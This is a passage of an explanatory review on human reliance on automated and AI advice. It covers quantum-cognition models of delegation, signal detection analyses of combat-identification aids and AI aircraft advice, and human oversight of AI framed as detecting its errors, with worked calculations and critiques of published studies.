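The second term contains the Markov behaviour, in which the analyst jumps between definite levels:

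- **Lᵢⱼ** represents a jump from level j to level i, and **γᵢⱼ** is the rate of such jumps. The sign Σ adds up the contributions of all possible jumps.
- **LᵢⱼρLᵢⱼ†** adds the probability that arrives at the new level. The dagger denotes a matrix's conjugate transpose, which swaps its rows and columns and reverses the sign of every imaginary part.
- **½{Lᵢⱼ†Lᵢⱼ, ρ}** subtracts the probability that has left the old level and shrinks the off-diagonal entries. The curly brackets mean the sum of the two matrices' products in both orders.

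The weight α sets the balance between the quantum and Markov parts of the equation, which is purely quantum at α = 0 and purely Markov at α = 1. For values in between, the expected rating oscillates at first and then settles. Humr and Canan borrow an analogy from earlier work that compares the Markov model to sand that the wind piles up against a wall, and the quantum model to water that hits the wall and flows back.

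### What the fitted parameters show

Humr and Canan fit one set of five parameters to the average delegation ratings of both groups. The last column of the table shows another set, calculated separately using their equation, that gives exactly the same predictions.

| Parameter | What it controls | Reported value | Equivalent value if α is 0.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| μQ | Quantum pull towards one end of the scale | 390.45 | 616.91 |
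| σQ | Quantum spread between neighbouring levels | 30.12 | 47.59 |
| μM | Markov pull towards one end of the scale | 5.95 | 2.50 |
| σM | Markov spread between neighbouring levels | 19.62 | 8.24 |
| α | Weight on the Markov part | 0.21 | 0.50 |

The two sets are equivalent because α only rescales the other parameters. The equation multiplies the quantum parameters by 1 − α and, in the version that Humr and Canan found to fit best, the Markov parameters by α. As long as α stays strictly between 0 and 1, changes in the other four parameters can exactly offset a change in α. The fit therefore determines only four independent quantities, so an α of 0.21 does not mean that the analysts' behaviour was 79 per cent quantum.

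The sum of squared errors was 248 for the group that stated an opinion and 274 for the group that did not. If each sum covers seven average ratings on a 0-to-100 scale, the model was typically off by about 6 points. That error is large for a model meant to explain the effect of asking for an opinion, because the two groups' delegation rates differed by at most about 5 percentage points.

Humr and Canan report a 54.8 per cent improvement on their previous modelling, with a difference of 226 in squared error. But if the error for the unasked group fell by 226 to 274, it started at 500. The new error would then be 54.8 per cent of the old one, an improvement of about 45 per cent.

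The choice of comparison model matters more than the size of the improvement. Five parameters is not excessive for 14 averages, but the useful comparison is with a purely Markov version, or with a simple classical model in which some images are more convincing than others. Humr and Canan report neither comparison, and they call their analysis exploratory. They also acknowledge a technical problem with the best-fitting version, which takes its jump rates directly from the Markov model. With those rates, the density matrix may not remain valid throughout the period, so the equation may stop producing legitimate probabilities.

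### Do preferences oscillate?

The strongest reason for using an open-system model comes from another experiment. Kvam, Busemeyer and Pleskac (2021) studied how preferences form and found that their strength oscillated over time. Humr and colleagues add that making an early choice strongly affected people's later average preference ratings, compared with those of people who had not chosen. An open-system model can account for both results, because its quantum part produces oscillations and a choice changes the state from which they continue.

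The imagery data provide little further support. The two groups' delegation rates rise and fall almost identically across the seven waiting times, with a correlation of 0.97. As with the agreement rates, differences between the images are a simpler explanation than a preference that oscillates for up to 35 seconds. A better test would show the same images at every waiting time.

Oscillation does not rule out classical models either. Humr and Canan contrast the quantum model with a Markov random walk that drifts towards one end of the scale and settles there. But some other Markov processes tend to cycle through their states. An analyst might do this by looking at the evidence for the label, then the evidence against it, then the evidence for it again. If many people start at the same point in such a cycle, their average rating rises and falls before it settles.

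### The case for quantum cognition

Supporters of quantum cognition rely on a much wider range of evidence than the imagery experiment. Pothos and Busemeyer argue that classical probability requires people to keep track of every combination of events, which quickly becomes unmanageable. In a quantum model, people have less to track, because they reason classically within sets of compatible questions and consider incompatible ones in sequence. The model is also more constrained than a collection of separate rules of thumb, because the same mathematics has to explain every finding.

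One of these findings comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In Shafir and Tversky's 1992 experiment, 3 per cent of players cooperated when they knew their opponent had defected, and 16 per cent when they knew the opponent had cooperated. When they did not know, 37 per cent cooperated. If these players had acted as they did in one of the two known cases, between 3 and 16 per cent would have cooperated. The imagery data contain no such result.

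Quantum models use similar mathematics to explain the conjunction fallacy. In Tversky and Kahneman's example, people read a description of Linda that suggests a feminist but not a bank teller, and judge it more likely that she is a feminist bank teller than that she is a bank teller. In the arrow picture, Linda's description puts the arrow almost at a right angle to the "bank teller" axis, so its shadow there is very short. Considering "feminist" first turns the arrow closer to the "bank teller" axis. In a worked example by Tull and Ozawa, the probability of "bank teller" is 2.4 per cent when considered directly and 9.3 per cent when "feminist" is considered first.

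Collapse also implies that frequent judgements should slow any change of mind, because in the quantum model each judgement can return the person to their previous view. Yearsley and Pothos (2016) asked people to judge a defendant's guilt as the evidence accumulated. Pothos and Busemeyer report that the quantum model reproduced the slowing, while a Bayesian model did not. If a similar effect occurred in AI-assisted work, analysts who had to restate their opinion at every step would be slower to abandon a label as contrary evidence arrived.

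### Question order and a prediction without parameters

The best-known evidence on question order comes from a 1997 Gallup poll, which asked 1,002 Americans whether President Bill Clinton and Vice-President Al Gore were honest. When the question about Clinton came first, 50 per cent said yes for Clinton and 68 per cent for Gore. When the question about Gore came first, 57 per cent said yes for Clinton and 60 per cent for Gore, so the gap fell from 18 points to 3. If people were only reporting opinions they already had, the order should have made no difference.

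Quantum models allow such effects but restrict their form. According to the question-order equality, the proportion of people who give the same answer to both questions, either two yeses or two noes, should not depend on the order. For example, suppose 50 of 100 analysts answer yes twice and 20 answer no twice. If reversing the questions raises the first number to 58, the second must fall to 12 to keep the total at 70.

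In the two-state picture, the chance that the second answer matches the first depends only on the angle between the two pairs of axes, so it is the same whichever question comes first. Order also makes no difference to this chance in models with more states. Let P and Q be the matrices that project the arrow onto "yes" for each question. The chance of a match is the expected value of 1 − P − Q + PQ + QP, which doesn't change when P and Q are swapped.

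Supporters value this prediction because it has no adjustable parameters. Wang and colleagues tested it in 2014 on 70 national surveys, each with between 651 and 3,006 participants, and Pothos and Busemeyer report that the results agreed well with it.

The equality could also provide a better test of Humr and Canan's theory than their fitted equation. At 5 seconds, 42 per cent of the asked group agreed and delegated, and 25 per cent disagreed and did not delegate. If another group made the delegation decision first, these two combinations should again account for a total of 67 per cent of answers. This assumes that only the questions change the analyst's state between the two answers.

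### Classical models in which a question changes the person

Humr and colleagues write that classical models fail to explain the Clinton–Gore result, but this is true only of models in which answering a question just reveals an existing opinion. In other classical models, answering can change the person. Tull and Ozawa prove that such models can reproduce any data from a sequence of decisions, as long as later questions do not affect earlier answers.

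Their method gives a simple classical model of the imagery data. An analyst starts in a third state, "not yet asked". The agree-or-disagree question moves 71 per cent of analysts to "agree" and 29 per cent to "disagree", and they then delegate at rates of 0.5966 and 0.1389. Analysts who skip the question delegate at a rate of 0.4118. The model reproduces the 5-second results exactly. As in the quantum account, an analyst who has not been asked neither agrees nor disagrees, but here the uncertainty follows classical rules and needs no superposition.

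The model does little more than list the results, as Tull and Ozawa acknowledge of their general method. They also describe a more informative classical model of the Clinton–Gore poll. Each person starts with an opinion of both men. After answering the first question, some people keep their opinion of the other man. Others change it to match their first answer, and a third group changes it to the opposite. With suitable proportions of each type, this model fits the poll with an error of 0.75 per cent.

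A model in which some people copy their first answer and others reverse it also satisfies the question-order equality. Whichever question comes first, people who copy always give two matching answers, people who reverse never do, and the rest match only if their original opinions did. The equality therefore does not show that judgement follows quantum rules. Pothos and Busemeyer respond that it is easier to build a model for a known result than to predict the result in advance, which is a fair point in favour of the quantum account, since it predicted the equality.

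Quantum models do not easily account for people who give the same answer when a question is repeated. Suppose an analyst agrees with a label, decides to delegate and then hears the first question again. In the two-state model, if the chance of delegating after agreeing is 60 per cent, the chance of agreeing the second time is also only 60 per cent. More generally, models that use the standard quantum rules for measurement cannot produce both order effects and answers that always stay the same. Pothos and Busemeyer point out that people may remember what they said, and cite a 2017 experiment by Busemeyer and Wang whose results supported the quantum predictions.

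Tull and Ozawa propose a stricter test, based on the Bell inequalities that physicists use to rule out certain classical explanations. People would watch a video and answer one question about the sound and one about the picture, with two possible questions for each. The experimenters would measure how often the answers matched for each of the four combinations. In a classical model with separate states for sound and picture, the sum of three of these rates minus the fourth cannot exceed 2, but in a quantum model it can reach about 2.41. The test is difficult because the question about the picture must not affect answers about the sound, or vice versa. Tull and Ozawa find that earlier claims of Bell violations in human concepts fail this requirement.

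### Testing whether interference is worth adding

Even if a classical model is always available, a quantum model could be the better explanation if it fitted a large body of data with fewer parameters. *Bridging the Gap Between Subjective Probability and Probability Judgments* (Huang, Busemeyer and colleagues, 2024) makes this kind of comparison. In its model, the quantum sequential sampler, a person has an internal probability for an event and gradually gathers evidence before giving a rating. Switching off interference leaves an otherwise identical classical model.

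They fitted both versions to data from 1,162 people, who each judged 78 probabilities about state election results. Adding interference significantly improved the fit for 576 of them, or 50 per cent, when chance alone would produce about 5 per cent. The quantum version also generalised better in tests. This is much stronger evidence than the imagery experiment provides, although the task did not involve AI advice and interference did not clearly improve the fit for half the participants.

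The model's complexity also keeps its flexibility a concern. Without simplifying assumptions, it could need 15 parameters for three pairs of events, so Huang and colleagues make the interference terms equal or opposite wherever possible. When this would push a term outside its permitted range, they reset it to the limit, and the question-order equality can then fail. They justify this with a more general quantum rule that allows for noisy measurements. But if a quantum model can fit data whether or not the equality holds, the surveys that satisfy it are weaker evidence for the theory as a whole.

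## Combat identification: deciding whether to fire with an automated aid

Combat identification means telling friendly, enemy and neutral forces apart so that soldiers fire only at the right targets. *Representing the Human Decision Maker in Combat Identification* (Dean and Handley, 2006) reports that friendly fire caused an estimated 10 to 15 per cent of casualties in the two world wars. In the 1991 Gulf War it caused nearly 80 per cent of British combat losses, partly because the enemy inflicted so few. In one incident that year, two American A-10 aircraft destroyed two British armoured vehicles and killed nine soldiers. The pilots were in the wrong place, had little training in recognising British vehicles and expected to see enemy ones.

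Researchers have mostly used signal detection theory to model decisions about whether to shoot. It is a classical, rather than quantum, model of how much evidence a person requires before acting.

Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, cite a four-stage description of combat identification: detecting a target, classifying it as, say, a tank, identifying whose side it is on, and acting. Shooting experiments often record only the action, which reflects both what the participant believed about the target and how bad they thought a mistake would be.

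### Evidence, hits and false alarms

Suppose a soldier sees 100 enemies and 100 friends in poor light, and judges how hostile each figure looks from its uniform, weapon and movement. Enemies look more hostile on average, but some friends look more hostile than some enemies. Signal detection theory represents this with two overlapping bell curves of equal width, one for enemies and one for friends, on a single scale of evidence that a figure is hostile. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d', which measures how well the soldier can tell enemies from friends.

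The soldier fires when the evidence exceeds a cut-off, the criterion c, measured from the midpoint between the peaks. Firing on an enemy is a hit, and firing on a friend is a false alarm. With a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0, the soldier fires on 77 of the enemies and 23 of the friends. A more cautious soldier with the same d' and a c of 0.5 fires on 60 enemies and 11 friends. Raising c spares more friends but also more enemies, whereas a higher d' improves both figures. With a d' of 2.5 and a c of 0, the soldier fires on 89 enemies and 11 friends.

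An experimenter works backwards from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

d' = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve. For example, z(0.77) is about 0.75 and z(0.23) is about −0.75, which gives a d' of 1.5 and a c of 0.

Bryant and Smith used these measures in a computer simulation in which participants played an infantry soldier and tried to shoot only enemies. In some blocks of trials, the appearance or behaviour of friends or enemies became less consistent. This changed participants' hit rates but had no detectable effect on false alarms or d'. Bryant and Smith conclude that participants lowered their criterion slightly when the enemies' features were uncertain and raised it by a larger amount when the friends' features were uncertain.

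That conclusion is less secure than it looks. Under the formulas, a change in the hit rate alone changes d' by twice as much as c, so a pure shift in criterion must also change the false alarm rate. That change may have been too small to detect. With a d' of 3, for example, raising c from 0 to 0.5 cuts the hit rate from 93 to 84 per cent but the false alarm rate only from 7 to 2 per cent.

### The best criterion

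The best criterion depends on how common enemies are and how bad each mistake is. Let p be the probability that a target is hostile, C_F the loss from firing on a friend and C_E the loss from sparing an enemy. The expected loss is (1 − p) × C_F from firing and p × C_E from holding fire. Firing is therefore better when the odds of hostility, p/(1 − p), exceed C_F/C_E.

The soldier starts with prior odds, which are the odds before looking closely. Evidence of strength x multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, meaning how much more common that evidence is among enemies than among friends. For two bell curves of equal width, the ratio is e^(d'x). The best criterion is the point where the resulting odds equal the cost ratio:

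prior odds × e^(d'c) = C_F / C_E

Taking logarithms gives:

c = [ln(C_F / C_E) − ln(prior odds)] / d'

When friend and enemy are equally likely and the two errors are equally bad, both logarithms are zero and the best cut-off is the midpoint. Suppose an automated aid displays a message that makes hostility 80 per cent likely, or odds of 4 to 1, before the soldier weighs the visual evidence. With a d' of 1.5, the best cut-off is then −ln 4 / 1.5, or −0.92, so the soldier should fire on evidence 0.92 standard deviations weaker than before. A soldier with a d' of 3 should move the cut-off only half as far, because someone who sees better gains less from the aid. If firing on a friend is four times as bad as sparing an enemy, the two logarithms cancel and the best cut-off returns to the midpoint.

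Prior odds and error penalties affect the criterion only through the difference between their logarithms. A soldier who expects many enemies can therefore have the same criterion as one who worries less about hitting friends.

Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, describes a Canadian model of firing decisions in which signs of hostility raise a soldier's arousal from a baseline until it crosses a threshold for action. To test the model, researchers had 28 reservists patrol a simulated village through four blocks of 12 encounters, with or without a warning of a general threat. After a warning, the reservists reported more hostile contacts and made marginally more false alarms, but their hits did not increase significantly. A higher baseline would explain this pattern, but a lower threshold would explain it equally well, because only the distance between the two determines when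 the soldier fires.

### What "unknown" means

One friend-or-foe aid consists of a laser device on the soldier's rifle and a transponder on each friendly soldier's helmet. If the transponder replies, the target is a friend. If there is no reply, the target is "unknown" and may be an enemy, a civilian or a friend with a faulty transponder.

"Unknown" is stronger evidence of an enemy when more friends reply. If 75 of 100 friends reply and none of 100 enemies do, and there are no civilians, the aid shows "unknown" for 125 targets, and 100 of them (80 per cent) are enemies. If only 50 friends reply, the share of enemies falls to 67 per cent, and the best shift in the criterion falls from 0.92 to 0.46 standard deviations.

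Robinson and Sorkin's (1985) contingent-criterion model describes a person who uses a separate criterion for each message from an aid. With this device, the soldier never fires after a reply and uses a lower criterion after "unknown". The table shows the result for a soldier with a d' of 1.5 when 75 friends reply.

| How the soldier uses the aid | Enemies spared, out of 100 | Friends fired on, out of 100 |
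|---|---|---|
| No aid | 23 | 23 |
| Spares anyone who replies, keeps the old cut-off for "unknown" | 23 | 6 |
| Spares anyone who replies, lowers the cut-off for "unknown" by 0.92 | 5 | 14 |

Lowering the cut-off produces the fewest mistakes in total, so it is the best policy if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. However, it more than doubles the number of friends shot compared with keeping the old cut-off. Dean and Handley warn of a similar effect, risk compensation, in which people offset the benefit of a safety measure by taking more risks. In this example the extra risk is a rational response to treating the two mistakes as equally bad, so an army that wants fewer friendly-fire deaths has to make clear that it considers shooting a friend the worse mistake.

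The calculation also assumes that the aid and the soldier's eyes fail independently, but dust may hide a friend's uniform and block the laser at the same time. "Unknown" is then weaker evidence of hostility than usual, and a soldier who lowers the cut-off by the full calculated amount will fire too readily.

### Experiments with friend-or-foe aids

*Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (Wang, Jamieson and Hollands, 2009) tested whether people adjust to the reliability of a combat identification aid. In a simulation, 24 participants decided whether to shoot at targets, both unaided and with an aid that answered "friend" or "unknown". The aid's reliability varied, and the researchers told half of the participants what it was. Those participants adjusted their criterion for shooting more appropriately than the others as reliability changed.

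Bryant, who summarises the project behind this study, explains that the team measured reliance by comparing each participant's criterion with the best one, which is determined by the proportion of enemies and the rewards for each outcome. Lowering the criterion too little after "unknown" counts as underreliance, and lowering it too far counts as overreliance. This comparison is more informative than counting how often people shoot at "unknown" targets, since even someone who ignores the aid will shoot at many of them.

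Participants who were not told the aid's reliability had trouble estimating it. Their beliefs about its reliability correlated with their trust in it, and their trust correlated with their reliance, but their beliefs and reliance were not closely related. The team took this to mean that trust connects the two. But with only 24 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.4 to be statistically significant, so the lack of a close relation between beliefs and reliance is weak evidence for that interpretation. In a second experiment, changing how participants activated the aid and how it displayed its answer affected their trust but generally not their reliance, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that trust drives reliance.

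A third experiment tested ways of displaying reliability. A graphic that faded as reliability fell improved participants' sensitivity. Showing the reliability and the identification in one display instead of separately led to more appropriate reliance.

Dzindolet and colleagues (2001), in *Predicting Misuse and Disuse of Combat Identification Systems*, had earlier examined overreliance, which they call misuse, and underreliance, which they call disuse. Bryant writes that soldiers appear to have difficulty relying appropriately on friend-or-foe devices, which may limit the devices' benefit.

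Bryant and Smith (2011), in *Comparison of Identify-Friend-Foe and Blue-Force Tracking Decision Support for Combat Identification*, compared a rifle-mounted friend-or-foe device with a hand-held display of friendly positions. With either device, the 24 participants hit more enemies and fewer friends than they did unaided. Participants leaned towards holding fire when they had no aid or the rifle-mounted device, and towards firing when they had the position display.

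These leanings may not show how cautious the participants were. In the example in the table, a soldier who keeps the old cut-off for "unknown" targets fires on 77 per cent of enemies and 6 per cent of friends. Applying the formula to those totals gives a c of 0.42, which looks cautious, but the soldier's criterion stayed at zero. The apparent caution arises because the aid screened out most of the friends. To measure the soldier's criterion, researchers must analyse the "unknown" targets separately.

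In a second experiment with another 24 people, Bryant and Smith delayed the position display by 10 seconds. False alarms rose significantly, but hits did not fall significantly. Participants also developed a strong tendency to fire, even when they knew about the delay. In the study by Wang and colleagues, by contrast, disclosing the aid's reliability helped. One possible reason is that people can judge fairly directly from a reliability figure how much weight to give "unknown", but they can't tell where a friend is now from knowing that positions are 10 seconds old. Even so, participants who knew about the delay should have treated an empty spot on the display as weaker evidence of an enemy.

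### Friendly or enemy aircraft?

These experiments were small, and the devices did little more than detect a transponder or plot its position. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by their features and completed five practice rounds with feedback. They then judged ten aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers they saw advice and could change their answers. Horowitz and Kahn presented the advice as coming from an AI or a human analyst, and described this adviser as either extensively tested or still being tested.

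Participants changed their answer 23 per cent of the time after seeing advice. The advice was right in a randomly chosen half of the conditions, so it should have contradicted about half of the first answers. If people switched only when the advice contradicted them, they adopted it in roughly 46 per cent of disagreements.

That figure is less alarming than it sounds, because most participants could barely do the task. They averaged 2.65 correct answers out of 5 during practice, compared with 2.5 expected from guessing. People whose d' for telling friendly from enemy aircraft is close to zero should follow even slightly informative advice. The advice in this experiment contained no information, but participants knew only how thoroughly the researchers said the adviser had been tested.

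Horowitz and Kahn focus on how switching varied with people's background in AI, a combination of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The predicted rate of switching after AI advice rose from 20 per cent at the lowest level to 25 per cent in the middle, then fell to 16 per cent at the top. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge overestimate it. But switching includes good changes as well as bad ones, so the peak in switching may not be a peak in overreliance. Few people were at the top of the scale, and only 25 participants correctly answered both questions testing their knowledge of AI.

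Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets changed their answers less often, and they paid more attention to how well tested the adviser was. They switched 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described it as extensively tested and 4.6 per cent when it was still being tested. The equivalent figures for civilians were 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. (The paper's summary tables give overall switching rates about twice as high, but with a similar gap between the groups.)

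In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong recommendation in 3.9 per cent of trials and civilians in 9.0 per cent. Kahn and colleagues report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which they call algorithm aversion. This figure is probably misleading, because it almost certainly includes people whose first answer already matched the advice and who had nothing to change. The percentages come from 516 trials for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, close to the 524 and 1,560 expected if the researchers counted every easy trial with AI advice. About half of those trials had correct advice, so 45 per cent of the total would mean that people rejected correct advice nine times out of ten.

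The same correction raises the overreliance figures. On trials with wrong advice, cadets switched to it about 8 per cent of the time and civilians about 18 per cent, which agrees with the paper's own regression estimates. But a person can switch to wrong advice only if their first answer was right. During practice, cadets were right 77 per cent of the time and civilians 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easy rounds were equally accurate, cadets given wrong advice abandoned about 10 per cent of their correct answers, and civilians about 35 per cent.

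Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education and training in AI may explain the difference, but acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Cadets were also much better at recognising the aircraft, which gave them more reason to trust their own judgement. The difference remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, but five practice rounds are a crude measure of ability. The civilians also took the survey three years earlier than the cadets, before chatbots became widespread.

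### Threat estimates on a soldier's display

A newer kind of aid estimates how likely a target is to be hostile and shows the estimate in the soldier's field of view. In *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition*, Gardony, Whitig and Okano (2024) simulated one in virtual reality and analysed the decisions of 29 active-duty US soldiers. A figure in camouflage walked towards the soldier, who had to decide from the pattern whether it was a friend or an enemy. A box surrounded the target in every condition. Two conditions also showed the estimated threat above the box, one as a bar and the other as a row of ten dots.

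Using the box alone, soldiers were wrong in about 10 per cent of their "enemy" decisions and 34 per cent of their "friendly" ones when the camouflage was unambiguous and the figure started nearby. In signal detection terms, they had a high criterion for calling someone an enemy. Gardony and colleagues attribute this to military training in avoiding friendly fire.

For figures that started farther away, the threat estimate appeared to remove this caution. With only the box, soldiers were wrong in 18 per cent of "enemy" decisions and 38 per cent of "friendly" ones. With the bar, both error rates were 39 per cent, and with the dots they were 33 and 37 per cent. Gardony and colleagues infer that soldiers trusted the estimate more when they could not see well. The simulated estimate became more accurate as a figure approached, so soldiers may have relied on it most when it was least accurate.

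The evidence for this change is uncertain. The 95 per cent interval for errors in "enemy" decisions at long range is 6 to 34 per cent with the box alone and 20 to 47 per cent with the dots, so the intervals overlap considerably. The researchers show that the gap between "enemy" and "friendly" errors was clearer without the estimate than with it, but they do not report a direct test of whether the gap changed. They also found little evidence that the estimates affected overall accuracy.

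### Holding fire to find out more

Most of these experiments offered only two final answers. Dean and Handley's commander can also send part of the force ahead as scouts. Units that cannot identify a target with enough confidence may also have to pause or change course. Serving officers told Dean and Handley that British units slowed down overnight after the 1991 attack by the A-10s, and that slowing down made the units less effective.

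Waiting can be included in the same expected-loss calculation. Suppose the loss is 20 for firing on a friend, 5 for sparing an enemy and 1 for waiting for more information. If the probability that the target is hostile is p, the expected loss is 20(1 − p) for firing and 5p for sparing the target.

| Probability of hostility | Expected cost of firing | Expected cost of holding off | Cost of waiting | Best response |
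|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 18 | 0.5 | 1 | Hold off |
| 50% | 10 | 2.5 | 1 | Wait |
| 80% | 4 | 4 | 1 | Wait |
| 90% | 2 | 4.5 | 1 | Wait |
| 97% | 0.6 | 4.85 | 1 | Fire |

Firing has a lower expected loss than waiting when 20(1 − p) is less than 1, which means p is above 95 per cent. Holding off has a lower expected loss than waiting when 5p is less than 1, which means p is below 20 per cent. Between these two values, the soldier should wait. If waiting were impossible, there would be a single threshold at 80 per cent, where firing and holding off both have an expected loss of 4. Waiting is therefore the best choice for some targets as long as its expected loss is less than 4.

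An aid's message moves both thresholds on the scale of evidence. With a d' of 1.5 and even prior odds, the soldier in this example fires immediately on only 11 per cent of enemies. A message that makes the target 80 per cent likely to be hostile raises that share to 39 per cent, and the soldier still waits on most of the remaining enemies. A log that recorded only "fired" and "did not fire" would not distinguish those waits from decisions to spare the target, so the soldier would look far more sceptical of the aid than they were.

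The fixed penalty of 1 for waiting is a simplification. It has to cover the danger of delay and any mistakes the soldier may still make afterwards, and these depend on how much the soldier learns in the extra time. A target walking towards the soldier soon becomes easier to recognise, but also more dangerous if it is an enemy.

Soldiers' timing does seem to respond to such penalties. In an earlier version of the virtual reality task, participants took an average of 15.7 seconds to decide. The average fell to 3.3 seconds after Gardony and colleagues added a running score and a small chance that the trial would end early, with an enemy shooting or a friend disappearing. They also moved the farthest starting point from 100 metres to 75, so the new incentives may not account for the whole change.

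### The same belief, different decisions

Suppose two soldiers see the same target and the same message from an aid, and both conclude that the target is 90 per cent likely to be hostile. The first uses the costs in the table and waits, because 90 per cent is below the 95 per cent threshold. The second gives firing on a friend a cost of 8 instead of 20, which lowers the threshold to 87.5 per cent, and fires. A third soldier, who trusts the aid more and puts the probability at 96 per cent, would fire with either set of costs. Grouping the soldiers by whether they fired would put the third with the second, even though the first and second trust the aid equally.

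This makes a much larger recent study harder to interpret. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in July in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, used a replica of an AI system for military targeting in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), participants tended to be averse to the AI's advice, especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Explanations reduced the aversion. The abstract's conclusion is that trust in military AI varies with the perceived stakes.

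Higher stakes could produce the same aversion to AI without changing how much officers trust either source. Suppose officers consider a target 92 per cent likely to be valid when a human analyst recommends it and 85 per cent likely when an AI does. They will approve both recommendations if they require 80 per cent for a strike with little collateral damage, but only the human's if they require 90 per cent when many civilians are nearby.

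Researchers can separate trust in the aid from concern about the consequences of errors more easily when they observe the same person with and without the aid. In the formula for the best criterion, the term for those consequences is the same in both conditions, so subtracting one criterion from the other removes it. Suppose a soldier with a d' of 1.5 has a criterion of 0.90 without the aid and 0.44 after "unknown". Both criteria are cautious, but their difference of 0.46, multiplied by 1.5, is about the natural logarithm of 2, so the soldier is treating "unknown" as if it doubled the odds of hostility. If it actually quadruples them, the soldier is underrelying on the aid, however much they fear hitting a friend.

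Wang, Jamieson and Hollands instead compared each participant's criterion with the calculated optimum, which is possible when the experimenter sets the penalties for errors. Comparing the same person with and without the aid doesn't require knowing the penalties, but it assumes that people set their criteria roughly as the formula describes and that the aid changes only their beliefs about the target. In the field, an aid may also change the penalties. A soldier may expect more blame for sparing an enemy after a warning from the aid than without one, and may therefore fire more readily without finding the aid any more convincing.

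## Telling good advice from bad: ten datasets of human decisions

In the combat experiments, d' measured how well soldiers could tell enemies from friends. Signal detection theory can also measure a different skill, telling an aid's right advice from its wrong advice, which people need when their job is to catch its mistakes.

### Oversight as error detection

Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) proposed this use of the theory in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. They argue that people can oversee an AI system effectively only if they reliably detect its errors. Sensitivity then describes how well people detect the AI's errors, and the criterion, which they call response bias, describes how readily people report them. If a hospital starts requiring a written justification for every override, its doctors may reject fewer of the AI's answers without becoming worse at spotting the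 wrong ones.

Langer and colleagues count both inaccurate and unfair outputs as errors. Unlike inaccuracy, which is a mismatch with the facts, unfairness depends on a chosen standard. One overseer of a hiring tool might expect it to select men and women at equal rates, while another might expect equal rates only among equally qualified applicants. They could judge the same recommendations differently, so a d' for detecting unfairness means little unless the researcher states the standard.

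An organisation may want more from an overseer than error detection. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) places error detection between two other forms of effective oversight. The least demanding is handover, in which a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limits of its competence. The most demanding is synergy, in which the person overrides wrong outputs and leaves correct ones alone, ideally well enough that the two together outperform either alone.

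### How often an advised person is right

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, provide a formula for testing whether people achieve this on questions with two possible answers. A person with accuracy p_H answers first and then sees the answer of an AI with accuracy p_AI. If they disagree, one of them must be right. The hit rate, HR, is how often the person switches when the AI is right, and the false alarm rate, FAR, is how often they switch when it is wrong. The person's final accuracy is:

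p_H × p_AI + p_H × (1 − p_AI) × (1 − FAR) + (1 − p_H) × p_AI × HR

The first term covers cases that the person and the AI both get right. The second covers cases where only the person is right and they keep their answer, and the third covers cases where only the AI is right and the person switches. Cases that both get wrong contribute nothing, because the model assumes that people never change their answer when the AI agrees with it. The formula also assumes that the AI's errors are independent of the person's.

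Berger and colleagues applied the model to ten existing datasets, with 41,809 choices by 1,229 people. The tasks included diagnosing skin cancer and bowel lesions, spotting fake videos and hotel reviews, and predicting whether offenders would be rearrested. People and the AI disagreed in about a third of cases. When the AI was right, people switched to its answer 34 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, they kept their own answer 80 per cent of the time, which means that they switched 20 per cent of the time. These rates give:

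d' = z(0.34) − z(0.20) = −0.41 + 0.84 = 0.43

c = −½[z(0.34) + z(0.20)] = −½(−0.41 − 0.84) = 0.63

A d' of 0.43 for telling right advice from wrong is low. Given one right and one wrong piece of contradicting advice, a person with this sensitivity would pick the right one about 62 per cent of the time. The positive c means people were reluctant to take advice.

If we treat an AI error as the signal, as Langer and colleagues do, d' stays the same but c becomes −0.63, so the same people now look inclined to report errors. They rejected 80 per cent of the wrong advice that contradicted them, but also 66 per cent of the right advice.

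Low sensitivity to bad advice doesn't mean that people were bad at the tasks. The model only includes cases where the person and the AI disagree, and in a task with two possible answers, the AI can be right in those cases only if the person has already misjudged the evidence. To switch to the AI's answer, the person has to distrust their own reading of that evidence, sometimes with no new information except that the AI disagrees.

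The averages also hide large differences between datasets. Four of the ten had no first answers, so Berger and colleagues inferred switching by comparing people who had advice with people who did not. If everyone without advice already agreed with the AI on a case, the researchers recorded the acceptance rate for that case as zero, even though there was no disagreement to resolve. This may make people look less willing to take advice than they were.

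### Sensitivity or reluctance?

Suppose a person is right 70 per cent of the time and an AI 77 per cent, which was the AI's average accuracy in the data. With the switching rates above, the formula gives:

- both right: 0.70 × 0.77 = 0.539
- only the person right, and keeps the answer: 0.70 × 0.23 × 0.80 = 0.129
- only the AI right, and the person switches: 0.30 × 0.77 × 0.34 = 0.079

The total is about 75 per cent. Advice makes the person more accurate, but they would do better by accepting every answer the AI gives. The next table shows how much they could gain from a better criterion and from better sensitivity.

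| Decision-maker | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Person without advice | 70% |
| Person with advice, as in the data (d' = 0.43, c = 0.63) | 75% |
| AI alone | 77% |
| Same sensitivity, best criterion (d' = 0.43, c = −0.84) | 78% |
| Better sensitivity, best criterion (d' = 1, c = −0.36) | 81% |

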